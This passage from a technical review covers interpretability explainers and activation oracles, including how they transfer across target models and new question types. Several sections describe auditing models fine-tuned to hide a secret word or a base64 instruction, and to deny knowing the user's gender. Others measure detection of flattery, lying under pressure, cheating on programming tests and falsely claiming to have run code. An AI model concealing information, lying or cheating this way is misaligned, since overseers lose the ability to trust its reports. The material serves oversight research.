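Qwen explains held-out features almost as well as the copy of the target does, reaching 92% of the copy's judged similarity and 90% of its simulator score. But it reaches only 42% of the copy's score on whole activations and 38% on differences, and untrained Llama does much better than Qwen on both. Testing only on held-out features would miss most of the gap between Qwen and the copy.

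A likely reason is that Qwen learned Llama's directions one at a time. Llama's vectors reach Qwen through a learned linear projection $\Pi$, so an activation made up of several features arrives as

$$\Pi h = \sum_{i} a_i\,\Pi d_i + \Pi r.$$

The sum still contains every feature that Qwen has learned to describe, but Qwen has to separate them, and its training data contained no mixtures. Llama's layers have processed such mixtures throughout training. If this explains the gap, adding whole activations to Qwen's training data should close much of it.

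The Llama-3-8B explainer matches the copy of the target on all four measures, to within about one standard error. When the target is Gemma-2-9B, its instruction-tuned version beats the target's own copy, while the unrelated Llama-3.1-8B scores 34.5 for judged similarity, barely above the nearest-neighbour baseline. Li and colleagues' hypothesis is therefore too strong as worded, but their results support the narrower claim that the target and its close relatives explain the target better than unrelated models do. The copy also predicts the results of patching and ablation better than an unrelated model does.

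### Similarity of activations

Li and colleagues suggest that an explainer does well when its activations resemble the target model's. They measured this resemblance in two ways. Dot-product similarity compares the two models' activations at the same layer and token position. Feature-pattern similarity takes texts on which one of the target's SAE features is strongly active and compares, token by token, how strongly each model's activations point along that feature.

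| Explainer | Feature-pattern similarity to the target | Dot-product similarity to the target | Score on whole activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 93.7% | 96.6% | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 88.6% | 85.3% | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained projection | 54.3% | 21.5% | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 0.1% | 21.1 |

The scores on whole activations and on differences both follow the same order as both similarities. The relationship is looser on held-out features, where the 70B explainer's simulator score ties with that of the target's copy. Four models are too few to establish a general rule, but the results suggest a simple explanation for privileged access. A model may explain itself better only because it can already read vectors in its own format, and a close relative uses nearly the same format.

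Qwen's similarity of almost zero does not mean that it represents different things from Llama. Both measures depend on the coordinates in which a model stores its information, and separately trained models have no reason to choose the same ones. Suppose that Qwen's activation for every text were simply a rotated copy of Llama's, $Rh$, where $R$ is a random rotation. The two models would contain exactly the same information, but their expected similarity would be

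$$\mathbb{E}_R\!\left[\frac{\langle Rh, h\rangle}{\lVert h\rVert^2}\right] = 0.$$

A linear map could undo the rotation completely, so how well another model can explain the target also depends on how well researchers can translate between the two formats.

The two versions of the 70B explainer test such a translation. In one, the projection from the target's 4,096 numbers to the 70B model's 8,192 started out random. In the other, Li and colleagues first trained the projection to bring the target's activations as close as possible to the 70B model's activations on the same web text:

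$$\min_{\Pi_\ell}\ \big\lVert h^{\mathcal{E}}_{\ell,t} - \Pi_\ell\, h^{\mathcal{M}}_{\ell,t} \big\rVert_2 .$$

Pre-training the projection raised the score from 12.6 to 33.8 on whole activations and from 12.2 to 20.6 on differences. This supports the idea that similarity matters, but the comparison exaggerates its effect. Li and colleagues trained the 70B explainer with LoRA, which also limited the projection to low-rank changes, so a projection that started random stayed mostly random. The pre-training also used activations from FineWeb, the web-text dataset that supplied the whole activations for the test. The gain was smaller on the differences, which came from another dataset.

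The pre-trained projection could probably be better too. The formula pairs layers by number, but layer 30 is near the end of the 8B model and less than 40% of the way through the 70B model's 80 layers. Pairing layers by relative depth might bring the two sets of activations closer together. As it stands, the 70B explainer does worse on whole activations than the untrained 8B target (33.8 against 43.3), so its greater size did not make up for the difference in format.

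### Using a finished explainer on an unrelated model

An explainer trained on one model will probably fail on an unrelated model without any retraining. If the new model's activations have a different length, the explainer cannot accept them as input. Even if the lengths match, the coordinates differ, so the direction that represents Portugal in one model may have no particular meaning in the other.

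Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) gave the explainer more help than this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (This is a different Li from the one cited above, and privileged information means information available from a model's internals but not from prompting it.) They trained Mistral's Ministral-8B-Instruct to answer LatentQA questions from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Because the explainer was trained on the target's activations, only the test questions were of a new kind.

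Those questions asked for facts in six categories, such as a country's currency or the company behind a product. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared in the first 20 tokens. An explainer built from Llama itself averaged 64% across the categories. The Ministral explainer averaged 8%. It scored 20% in its best category, the sport an athlete plays, and zero on currencies.

Ministral failed even though it knew most of the facts. It averaged 68% when it received the text and the question instead of the activations, but it couldn't use Llama's activations to find out which fact the question was about. In the examples that Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues show, the Ministral explainer usually got the topic right on questions like those in its training data. Qwen's scores follow the same pattern, staying high on cases like the training data and falling sharply on new ones.

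They also tried Patchscopes, an untrained method, with a learned map from Llama's activations to Ministral's. It averaged 8%, but the same method averaged only 12% when Llama interpreted its own activations, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much changing models reduces performance.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues concede that they may not have trained the Ministral explainer well enough, since they reused the settings they chose for Llama. They do not claim that one model cannot explain another. But if an explainer performs poorly even after training on the target model's activations, there is little reason to expect one without that training to do well.

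### Training only a new adapter

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* reports much better results across models, using an adapter with far more capacity than a single linear projection. The adapter expands the target's activation into eight vectors. Learned queries then attend to these vectors through two layers, and the outputs enter the explainer's prompt as if they were word embeddings. In full training, the adapter first learns to reconstruct text, then trains together with the explainer's LoRA weights to answer questions.

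To transfer the explainer to a new target, the researchers kept the language model and its LoRA weights fixed and trained a new adapter from scratch. They tested this in both directions between Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The scores below are ROUGE-L, which measures how much of an answer's wording matches a reference answer in the same order, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Target | Explainer | All questions | Factual questions |
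|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B, full training | 0.254 | 0.233 |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B trained on Llama, new adapter | 0.260 | 0.239 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, full training | 0.286 | 0.295 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B, full training | 0.274 | 0.265 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B trained on Qwen, new adapter | 0.257 | 0.240 |

With Qwen3-4B as the target, the explainer reused from Llama scores 0.260, compared with 0.254 for full training. The test has 1,500 questions and each average has a standard error of about 0.007, so the two are best treated as tied. This is also the easier direction for transfer, because the reused explainer is built from Qwen3-4B and so ends up reading activations from its own original model.

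In the other direction, reusing the explainer on another model's activations lowers the score from 0.274 to 0.257, a loss of 6% across all questions. The loss on factual questions is 9%. These are the stricter test, because the fine-tuned explainer could answer many of the classification questions fairly well without the activation.

The transfer still requires a lot of training. In the paper's default design for Llama, the adapter has 241 million trainable parameters and the LoRA update has 132 million, so reusing the LoRA weights reduces the number to train by only about a third. With a separate adapter for each layer, covering all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B would take 7.7 billion trainable parameters, almost as many as the target model itself has.

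Training a 4-billion-parameter explainer for a 12-billion-parameter target took 14.3 GPU-hours per pass over the data, compared with 33.6 for an explainer built from the target. Part of the difference comes from storing the target's activations in advance, so that the target doesn't have to stay in memory. The two explainers' validation losses differed by only 0.059.

The training answers also transfer easily, because they describe the input text. Another language model wrote the 951,000 question-answer pairs from short passages, so researchers can reuse them for any target by running it on the same passages. Labels for SAE features don't transfer this way, because a new target needs a new SAE, and its features need new labels. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* therefore doesn't show that an explainer trained on tool outputs can move to a new target with as little work.

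Its results do help explain why Qwen did so badly on Llama's whole activations in Li and colleagues' experiment. After full training on whole activations from Llama-3.1-8B, an explainer built from Qwen3-8B scored 0.283, and one built from Llama scored 0.286. One built from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.296. An explainer built from an unrelated model can do about as well as one built from the target model if it is trained on the kind of vector it will be tested on.

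The test questions, however, came from the same 15 sources of text as the training questions. On held-out features, where test and training cases were also alike, Li and colleagues' Qwen explainer too reached over 90% of the score of the target's copy. The large gaps appeared only when the kind of vector or question changed. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* shows that one model can learn to read another's activations, but leaves open whether its explainers would do as well as the target's own copy on unfamiliar cases.

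### Fine-tuned versions of the target

Fine-tuning usually changes a model much less than training a new one from scratch, so an explainer trained on the original model is more likely to still work on a fine-tuned version. The similarity of 85 to 89% between Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version gives some idea of how much of the format stays the same. Karvonen and colleagues tested this directly by training each activation oracle only on activations from an original model, then using it on fine-tuned versions without further training.

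Three of their tests used models that other researchers had fine-tuned to keep a secret:

- In the Taboo test, 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B-IT each give hints about a secret word, such as "gold" or "moon", without saying it. The word itself does not appear in the fine-tuning data.
- In the gender test, versions of the same model act as if the user has a particular gender but deny knowing it.
- In the side-constraint test, a version of Llama-3.3-70B follows an instruction encoded in base64, a way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols, without revealing it.

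For each test, the experimenters gave the target a prompt that asked for the secret, and the target responded without revealing it. The oracle then received one direct question and the activations from the whole prompt. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two versions of the question by hand for each test and used a separate set of prompts to choose the better one.

On Taboo, the oracle named the secret word in 21% of cases, while the best existing interpretability method did so in 4%. On the side-constraint test, the figures were 59% and 52%. The existing methods used procedures of up to four steps, tuned by hand for each test. On two of the three tests, the oracle also matched or beat the best method that used only the target's text output. That method had the target complete a user message beginning with words such as "The secret is".

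Taboo gives the clearest evidence that an oracle can transfer to a fine-tuned target, because the secret word appears nowhere in the prompt. In the side-constraint test, the prompt contains the secret in encoded form, so an oracle that recovered the prompt's text might be able to decode the instruction itself. The oracle still missed the Taboo word almost four times out of five, although Karvonen and colleagues found that giving it a single token's activation worked better than giving it the whole sequence.

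Gemma already knew words like "gold" before the fine-tuning, so the target can give hints about gold while representing the word much as the original model did, in a format the oracle has already learned. An explainer should have more trouble when the fine-tuning adds new facts. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested this with PersonaQA, a collection of invented people with attributes such as a home country and a favourite food. They fine-tuned a Llama model on biographies and interviews of these people, then applied an existing LatentQA explainer to its activations.

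The data came in three versions. In the standard version, each person has attributes that fit their name, such as a favourite dish typical of their country of origin. In the shuffled version, the attributes are real but randomly assigned, and in the fantasy version, both the people and the attributes are made up. The explainer's average accuracy across six attributes was 33% on the standard version, 3.5% on the shuffled version and zero on the fantasy version.

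The standard version is a weak test because an explainer can often guess a person's country from the name. On the shuffled version, the explainer has to find out what the target has learned about each person, and it mostly fails. The fantasy version also requires it to produce names it has never seen. A separate check confirmed that the targets had learned the fantasy facts. Activation oracles did somewhat better in Karvonen and colleagues' own test with invented biographies, so broader training may help with newly learned facts.

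One remedy is to fine-tune the explainer on the same new data as the target. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tried this with a larger fantasy collection, in which each attribute had at most ten possible values. The explainer's average accuracy rose to 24%. They then gave the same explainer activations from a Llama model that had never seen the fantasy data. The explainer's accuracy should have fallen to zero, or at most to chance, but it averaged 27%.

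The explainer was therefore answering from its own knowledge of the people, whether or not the target had any. Updating the explainer in this way makes it less useful for finding out what the target knows. For example, if a laboratory asked whether a new training run had taught the target some dangerous fact, an explainer trained on the same data could answer yes even if the target had not learned it.

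### When the target keeps changing

The explainers discussed so far are separate from the target model, and their training examples describe one fixed version of it. A developer could instead train a model to explain itself while the rest of its training continues. The training explanations would then go out of date as the model changed, and the model's answers might too.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues, in *Introspective Coupling*, a paper at the 2026 ICML conference, report that this often doesn't happen. They trained language models on explanations of how similar models behave. Let $\mathcal{M}_0$ be the model that the training explanations describe, $\mathcal{M}_1$ the model trained on them, and $F(\mathcal{M}_1, \mathcal{M})$ a measure of how well the explanations that $\mathcal{M}_1$ gives fit the behaviour of $\mathcal{M}$. Plain imitation would make the explanations fit $\mathcal{M}_0$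 best. Guo and colleagues frequently found the opposite:

$$F(\mathcal{M}_1, \mathcal{M}_1) > F(\mathcal{M}_1, \mathcal{M}_0).$$

They call this introspective coupling. Suppose the training explanations come from a model that gives up a correct answer when a user objects, and the model trained on them gives up correct answers less often. With coupling, the second model's explanations would describe its own behaviour, even though the training examples described only the first model's.

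Coupling also held when other training was changing the model's behaviour at the same time. On tasks that included sycophancy and refusals, the explanations followed the change without new training examples, even when the labels were noisy. However, coupling fails if the training explanations drift too far from the model's actual behaviour at any point during training.

A developer who wants a model to explain its own behaviour after an update might therefore not have to collect new explanations each time. It is less clear whether this applies to explainers of SAE features or activations. Guo and colleagues studied explanations of behaviour, where the model can draw on whatever produces that behaviour. To describe an inserted vector, an explainer has to know what the vector means in the target model, and that knowledge may not update when the explainer's own behaviour changes.

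Coupling could even be harmful when the explainer is separate from the target. Suppose an explainer starts as a copy of the target and is fine-tuned to predict whether the target's answer depends on a hint. Fine-tuning changes the copy but not the target. If coupling occurs, the explainer may come to describe how it now responds to hints itself, when the user wants to know how the target responds. Researchers could test for this by running the ablation on both models and counting how often the explanations match each one, especially in cases where the two behave differently.

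When a target model is updated, someone using a separate explainer could first compare the old and new versions' activations on the same texts. This needs no labels, and low similarity would be a good reason to retrain the explainer or its adapter. High similarity would be less informative, because it is an average over many texts. An update that added a few facts, as in PersonaQA, might hardly change the average and still leave the explainer unable to report them.

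## New questions and new question types

Users will want to ask explainers new questions, as well as trained questions about new features, layers and target models. The smallest change is to reword a trained question. A slightly larger one is to ask it about a new case, such as a patching experiment on an unfamiliar sentence. A larger change still is to ask about a new property of the same vector, such as the language of a text when training covered only its sentiment. The largest is to ask a question normally answered by another tool, such as having an explainer trained on feature labels predict what happens when the vector replaces an activation.

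### New wordings

Li and colleagues use six wordings for feature descriptions, five for patching and one for ablation, and report no test on wordings left out of training. The patching and ablation explainers also learn to answer with one of two fixed sentences. These explainers were not trained on questions that users phrase freely or on requests for a reason.

Activation oracles are trained on more varied questions. For each yes/no classification task, Karvonen and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about 20 versions of the question. Their tests on new tasks change both the question and its wording, so the results don't isolate the effect of wording.

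A fine-tuned model can do much worse when the form of a question changes. Karvonen and colleagues trained target models on invented biographies, and these models got over 80% right on open questions such as "What is Maria Silva's favorite sport?" but only about 55%, close to chance, on yes/no questions about the same facts. Explainers learn by the same kind of fine-tuning, so they could be just as brittle. There is some sign of this in the oracles for Claude Haiku 3.5, whose scores on yes/no questions and on open questions sometimes moved in opposite directions as the learning rate varied. Tuning an oracle for one form of question can therefore make it worse at another.

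### New cases of patching and ablation

For patching, Li and colleagues took pairs of sentences from CounterFact, like the two about Paris and Rome, and added a list of possible answers to each prompt. After "Paris is the capital of", the target must answer France, Spain, UK, Italy, Egypt or "unknown". Both sentences in a pair have the same list, and the explainer sees it too, so predicting the new output is close to choosing among six words. With Llama-3.1-8B as the target, they had about 13,500 training cases and 5,600 test cases.

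The ablation questions come from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Li and colleagues added a hint naming one of the four options at random, then recorded the target's answer with and without it. They chose the hint's wording for each target to get enough cases where it changed the answer and enough where it didn't. The hint presented the option as the answer to the question for Qwen3-8B, and as the answer to a "previous, unrelated question" for Llama. Each target had 12,642 training cases and 1,395 test cases.

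An exact match requires the explainer to predict both whether the output changes and what it is afterwards. All figures are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Target | Explainer | Patching, exact match | Patching, has-changed F1 | Ablation, exact match | Ablation, has-changed F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 80.2 | 83.4 | 87.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1 | 73.9 | 58.1 | 70.5 |
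| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0 | 24.4 | 8.9 | 44.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6 | 77.5 | 63.8 | 74.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 41.7 | 75.1 | 56.7 | 71.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 3.2 | 31.4 | 8.1 | 33.4 |

Training greatly raises exact match, but the untrained models are a weak baseline. Guessing at random whether the output changes would give a has-changed F1 of about 50 on patching, but the untrained models score only 24.4 and 31.4. They probably don't understand the unusual prompt, so part of the gain comes from learning the task's format.

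The untrained model's score of 8.9 on ablation also looks too low. Li and colleagues report that untrained Qwen predicted a change only 8.6% of the time and gave the right answer in 96.4% of the unchanged cases. A third of the test cases are unchanged, so its exact-match score should be at least 23%. The comparison between two trained explainers is more informative.

On ablation, Qwen explains itself 25 points better than Llama explains it, possibly because Qwen can more easily find the answer it would give without a hint. A random hint agrees with that answer about a quarter of the time. Qwen's answer changed in 67% of the test cases, so it followed roughly nine out of ten of the hints that disagreed with it. An explainer could therefore do well by working out Qwen's answer without the hint and predicting a change whenever the hint differs. A copy of Qwen can find that answer by doing the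 exam question itself, whereas Llama has to learn which questions Qwen gets wrong and what wrong answers it gives.

The explainer's patching scores may also come partly from a shortcut. Li and colleagues aimed to balance changed and unchanged cases at every position and block of layers, but their published counts for Llama are balanced only overall. For one of the five types of token, the output changed in every test case. For the part of the sentence that states the relation ("is the capital of"), it changed in only 9% of cases outside the first block. On the published counts, a rule that looked up the type of token and the block, then gave the more common outcome in training, would have a has-changed F1 of 82, higher than the trained explainer's 77.5. This rule isn't enough to predict the new output, but even there the activation seems to help little, since withholding it from Qwen's explainer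 lowers exact match only from 64.0 to 59.9.

It is unclear how new the test cases are, because Li and colleagues don't say how they separated them from the training cases. They don't mention keeping any relation, subject or wording out of training. They also patched each pair of sentences at many positions and blocks. Unless they kept all the cases from a pair together, an explainer could be tested on a sentence after training on other positions in it, and would already have learned the target's normal answer. A stricter split would leave a whole relation out of training, for example by training on capitals and languages and testing on people's professions.

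### A separate explainer for each tool

Li and colleagues describe these experiments as generalisation across tasks, but they trained a separate explainer for feature descriptions, for patching and for ablation, so it is the training method that generalises. Their results show that a model can learn to imitate any of the three tools, but not that an explainer trained on one tool can answer the questions that another is used to answer.

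An explainer trained on feature labels may not be able to predict the outcome of patching. A feature label describes which inputs make a vector active. The outcome of patching depends on what the later layers do with the vector in a particular sentence, and two vectors with the same label can have different effects there. Training on labels doesn't reward an explainer for predicting those effects.

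The existing data would be enough for a test. One would train an explainer on two of the tools, test it on the third, $j$, and compare it with an explainer trained on all three:

$$R_j = \frac{S_j(\text{all but } j) - S_j(\text{none})}{S_j(\text{all}) - S_j(\text{none})}.$$

Here $S_j$ is the score on tool $j$'s questions after the training named in brackets. An $R_j$ of 0 means that training on the other tools doesn't help with tool $j$'s questions. An $R_j$ of 1 means that the explainer needs no training on tool $j$. Every explainer should get the same instructions about how to answer, so that the unfamiliar answer format doesn't determine the result.

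### New properties of the same activation

Activation oracles provide the broadest evidence on new questions about a vector. Their training answers come from text rather than from a tool. Their training includes seven classification datasets, which cover truth, factual relations, sentiment, gender, logical entailment, named entities and verb tense. Karvonen and colleagues tested them on seven other datasets, using 250 examples from each and giving the oracles the activation of a single token near the end of the text.

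Some of the new questions closely resemble the training questions. Three ask whether a headline is about Donald Trump, Barack Obama or China, while training questions asked whether a text mentions a given name, such as London. Another asks whether a historical figure is male, and training questions already asked whether a text was about a man. The other three tasks, which differ more from the training questions, are to identify the language, the topic of a news story, and whether the subject of a sentence is one person or several.

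Untrained models performed near chance on the new datasets, and oracles trained on the full mixture generalised well. Oracles trained only on LatentQA data did worse, which Karvonen and colleagues expected because LatentQA contains no classification tasks. Part of the improvement from the full mixture may therefore come from practice with yes/no questions. The published charts combine the scores from all seven datasets, so it is hard to tell whether the oracles did as well on language as on the near-repeats.

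In the auditing tests, an oracle has to identify information that fine-tuned models do not reveal. The questions about the secret word and the hidden instruction are open-ended, while the gender question allows only "Male" or "Female". The table gives the published accuracies for two training mixtures when the oracle received activations from the whole prompt.

| Test | LatentQA data only | Full mixture |
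|---|---|---|
| Secret word (Taboo) | 4.4% | 21% |
| User's gender | 91% | 97% |

More varied training helps on both, but the choice of activations can matter as much. The oracle trained only on LatentQA scored 4.4% on Taboo when given activations from the whole prompt, and 21.6% when given a single token's activation. The higher score is as high as that of the oracle trained on the full mixture and given activations from the whole prompt.

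The questions in these tests are less new than the models they are about. The classification data had already covered the subject of the gender test. In the side-constraint test, the oracle has to reproduce a hidden instruction "word for word", and LatentQA is a collection of questions about hidden instructions. Success mainly shows that an oracle can find a familiar kind of information in a new model.

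### From descriptions to causes

Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether training an oracle on answers from interpretability tools helps it with other questions. One task used four yes/no questions about each SAE feature whose label had passed their quality check, such as whether the feature is related to stadiums. In the other, the oracle had to reproduce the five passages that activate a feature most strongly. Adding this data modestly improved scores on some of the held-out classification tasks but helped little or not at all on the auditing tests, where some scores fell slightly. The oracles became much better at describing SAE features, but their descriptions were no better than the GPT-5 mini labels they had learned from.

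Questions about causes are a harder test for explainers trained to describe content. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE, a pipeline that finds surprising behaviour and searches for its cause by experiment. It samples 30 responses to each of many real user prompts, and a language model picks out an unexpected behaviour. An agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

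In one case, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for a short random-number program in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the program's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30, so the misleading names were the main cause.

Each investigation produces claims that a certain edit changes a certain behaviour. A claim counts as true if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed it by at most 15 points. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 these claims along with the conversation, and asked how likely each was to be true. In some runs, Opus also had access to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or labelled SAE features. None of the three improved Opus's predictions for either target model.

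The tools usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely the connection between them. The autoencoder's text included an explicit causal link for only 0.6% of the claims where the edit did change the behaviour. Opus could ask the oracle any question, so the question format was not the obstacle. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues leave open whether the oracle never learned to read causes from activations or the activations don't contain them.

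### Training on observed behaviour

The same investigations can supply training answers based on observed behaviour rather than on a text or an interpretability tool. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B to read their own conversation and predict whether an edit would change what they did. These models explain their behaviour and receive no activations as input, so their task resembles Li and colleagues' ablation task, but with a far wider range of edits.

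The trained models improved on three kinds of held-out case. The first was new investigations of ordinary user prompts, and the second was conversations produced by PETRI, an automated tool designed to provoke bad behaviour. On both, the models came within 0.03 of Opus 4.8 in AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim scores higher than a randomly chosen false one (0.5 is guessing). The third was questions about hints, which the training did not target. The models had to say whether their own answer would change if a suggested exam answer, or a user's opinion about a moral dilemma, were removed. They improved clearly on these questions and approached or matched Opus.

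According to Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, earlier training on hints had transferred only from one hint format to another, so this is a wider transfer. The form of the question stayed the same, though, because a hint is another part of the prompt that an edit can remove. The model has learned to judge the effects of edits in general and applies this to a new kind of edit.

Results were weaker when the style of explanation changed. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues also trained the models to write open-ended explanations, using reports from the same investigations. On the hint questions, the 397-billion-parameter model's accuracy at saying whether the hint had influenced it rose from 0.59 to 0.68, compared with 0.64 for Opus. The 8-billion-parameter model did not improve. On new investigations, they had other models use the explanations to predict the effects of edits. Weak models predicted better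 with the explanations, but strong ones predicted worse, because the explanations were confident but often wrong about the effects. Both styles were based on the same experiments, so training on good evidence about causes is not enough for a model to learn to explain them in its own words.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) also trains on observed behaviour, but tests on more varied questions. It adds a separate role, called the observer, to Qwen3.6-27B. The observer answers questions about what the model does in its normal role as an assistant. Half of the initial training questions are about what the assistant will do next, with answers taken from five sampled responses. The other half are about a trait that a hidden system prompt gave the assistant, such as talking like a pirate. The observer is later trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering.

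The tests cover other kinds of behaviour, including flattery, lying under pressure, cheating on programming tests and claiming to have run code that never ran. Without reasoning, the observer has a mean AUROC of 0.907, compared with 0.796 for an activation oracle for the same model and 0.776 for asking the assistant directly. The observer reads the whole conversation, whereas the oracle gets only activations, so the comparison is weak evidence about which training data is better. Every test also reduces to a yes/no judgement, and the paper does not measure whether the observer's free-form answers are right. The test for cheating has only 40 cases.

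The two projects' results conflict on whether a model learns more about itself than another model could. In Karvonen, Ong and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on Qwen3-8B's data predicted Qwen as well as Qwen predicted itself, and the reverse was also true. In the other project, two outside models trained on the observer's data scored only 0.684 and 0.647. But an outside model that read the conversations without this training scored 0.828, which suggests that something went wrong in training the other two.

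The first result also conflicts with Li and colleagues' finding that self-explanation has a large advantage on hints. This may be because that advantage comes from the model's access to its own answer to an exam question. Such access helps much less in predicting how an edit to a long conversation will change the response.

### A general skill or familiar information

Several results suggest that varied training teaches an explainer something more general than its training questions. Replacing some of an oracle's question-answering examples with text prediction improved most of its scores on questions, although text prediction contains no ordinary questions. The observer scored highest (0.904) when trained on an even mix of its two kinds of question, compared with 0.878 for predictions alone and 0.890 for hidden traits alone. If explainers learned each type of question separately, mixing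 in another type should not help with tests that resemble neither.

The opposing view is that the new questions ask for information that training had already taught the explainer to find. Let $a(v)$ be the answers to all the training questions about an activation $v$, and let $g(v)$ be the answer to a new one. If the new answer follows from the old ones, so that

$$g(v) = F(a(v))$$

for some simple rule $F$, the explainer only has to learn or guess the rule. "Is this headline about China?" follows from knowing which names the text mentions. Text prediction makes this problem worse for anyone designing a test, because an explainer that can predict the surrounding words already has most of what it needs to identify the language, the topic or the sentiment.

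An explainer can fail when the information is less familiar. Recovering the gist of a passage isn't enough to recover the names and numbers in it. The explainer in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* did poorly on factual questions until its training included them.

A test of general skill would therefore use pairs of activations that have the same answers to every training question but different answers to the new one. Such pairs are hard to find for questions about text if the training includes text prediction. They are easier to find with patching, because two activations from similar passages can have different effects when they replace the same activation in a third sentence. An oracle trained only on text has had no examples of these effects.

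## Whether the explainer reads the activation or guesses from other cues

A correct answer about an unseen case does not show that the explainer read the activation. The prompt may contain the text that the target model processed, and the explainer can often work out the answer from that text. If some answers are much more common than others, the explainer can do well by giving the common ones. It can also recover the text from the activation and then answer as any reader of that text would, a shortcut called text inversion.

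Suppose two models are given the same exam question, which ends with "Hint: The answer is B", and both answer B. One, the solver, works out the answer and ignores the hint. The other, the copier, cannot solve the question and repeats the hint. An explainer receives an activation from each model and must predict whether that model's answer would change without the hint. The correct prediction is no for the solver and yes for the copier.

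Let $R(h)$ be the text that the explainer recovers from an activation $h$, and suppose its answer $G$ depends only on this text and the question $q$. Both models read the same text $x$, so if the recovery is accurate,

$$G(R(h_{\text{solver}}), q) = G(x, q) = G(R(h_{\text{copier}}), q).$$

An explainer that relies on text inversion gives the same answer for both models and is wrong about one of them, so over many such pairs it is right half the time. If the question is instead which subject the exam covers, the correct answer is the same for both models, and the explainer gets every case right.

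Testing on a single target can hide that an explainer is guessing. An explainer trained only on the copier can learn that the answer always changes, and it will then be right about the copier on new exam questions without using the activation.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) makes the more general point that having the activations as well as the transcript can help only with claims that the transcript doesn't settle.

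### Predicting a patch without its activation

In the patching task, the activation is the explainer's only direct information about the sentence it came from. If the target sentence is "Paris is the capital of" and the experimenter inserts an activation from a sentence about Rome, nothing else in the prompt identifies the other city as Rome. Li and colleagues retrained their explainers without this activation, but still gave them the target sentence, its list of possible answers, the token position and the layers.

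Without the activation, exact match fell from 64.0% to 59.9% when Qwen3-8B explained itself, and from 48.6% to 45.2% when Llama-3.1-8B did. With standard errors of 0.4 and 0.7 points, these drops are too large to be chance, so the activation does help. But both explainers kept about 93% of their score without it.

Part of this is easy to explain. When the patch leaves the output unchanged, the explainer only has to know the target's normal answer to the Paris sentence. The changed cases are more surprising. Suppose the output changes in half the cases, as Li and colleagues intended, and let $p$ be the share of changed cases in which the explainer without the activation names the right new output. It names the right output in 68.6% of all cases for Qwen. Even if it makes no mistakes on the unchanged cases,

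$$0.686 \le 0.5 + 0.5\,p, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \ge 0.37.$$

Guessing evenly among the five other options would pick the new answer 20% of the time. The explainer therefore gets some information about the new answer from a source other than the activation.

The explainer could be guessing from the token position. Some patches replace the activation at a word in the list of options. When that word was the option that answers the other sentence ("Italy" in this example), the output always changed. These cases make up about a sixth of the changed test cases for Llama. An explainer could learn that a patch at "Italy" often makes the model answer "Italy". The explainer may also have trained on other patches between the same two sentences.

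The ablation also bears on privileged access. Llama, trained to explain Qwen with the activation, scores 54.1%, which is less than Qwen scores without it. Qwen's lead over Llama splits into two parts:

$$64.0 - 54.1 = \underbrace{(64.0 - 59.9)}_{4.1} + \underbrace{(59.9 - 54.1)}_{5.8}.$$

Qwen leads Llama by 9.9 points when both get the activation, and by 5.8 when only Llama gets it. A fair comparison would remove the activation from both, but Li and colleagues did not train Llama without it. If the activation doesn't make Llama worse, Llama would score at most 54.1% without it, and Qwen would lead by at least 5.8 points from the text alone. Better reading of the activation can then account for at most 4.1 of the 9.9 points. With Llama as the target, the lead of 6.9 points splits about evenly, into 3.4 and 3.5.

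The results for has-changed F1 are less clear. When Llama explains itself, it scores 77.5 with the activation and 73.9 without it. Qwen scores 75.1 with the activation, so Llama outscores it only when Llama also has the activation.

A defender of privileged access can reply that a model may simulate itself from the text. The explainer starts as a copy of Qwen, so when it reads the Paris sentence, its layers compute much of what the target's do. It can find the target's normal answer, and perhaps how strongly the target favours it, without receiving any vector. This would fit the result on the input ablation task, where the copy has its largest lead and no explainer receives an activation. It would also fit the hypothesis as Li and colleagues word it, which doesn't specify how a model arrives at its explanation.

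Simulation is useful for predicting a target's ordinary behaviour but poor for detecting unusual behaviour. If someone fine-tunes the target and keeps the old explainer, the explainer will simulate the old model. If a run goes wrong, simulating a normal run from the same text won't reveal the error.

Retraining the explainer without the activation shows how much the activation adds to the other cues, but not how much the original explainer relied on the activation, because a retrained explainer may learn to use cues that the original didn't. To measure that reliance, one could keep the original explainer and the Paris sentence but replace the Rome activation with one from a sentence about Madrid. If the target's output then changes to Spain and the explainer still predicts Italy, the explainer isn't reading the activation.

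### A bias vector shared by every input

The explainer is less able to guess a feature's description from text, because the prompt contains a vector and no passage. It can still guess from what feature labels usually look like. Pepper and colleagues found that most of the improvement in their adapters' loss comes from the bias vector $b$ in $f(h) = \alpha h + b$, which is the same for every feature.

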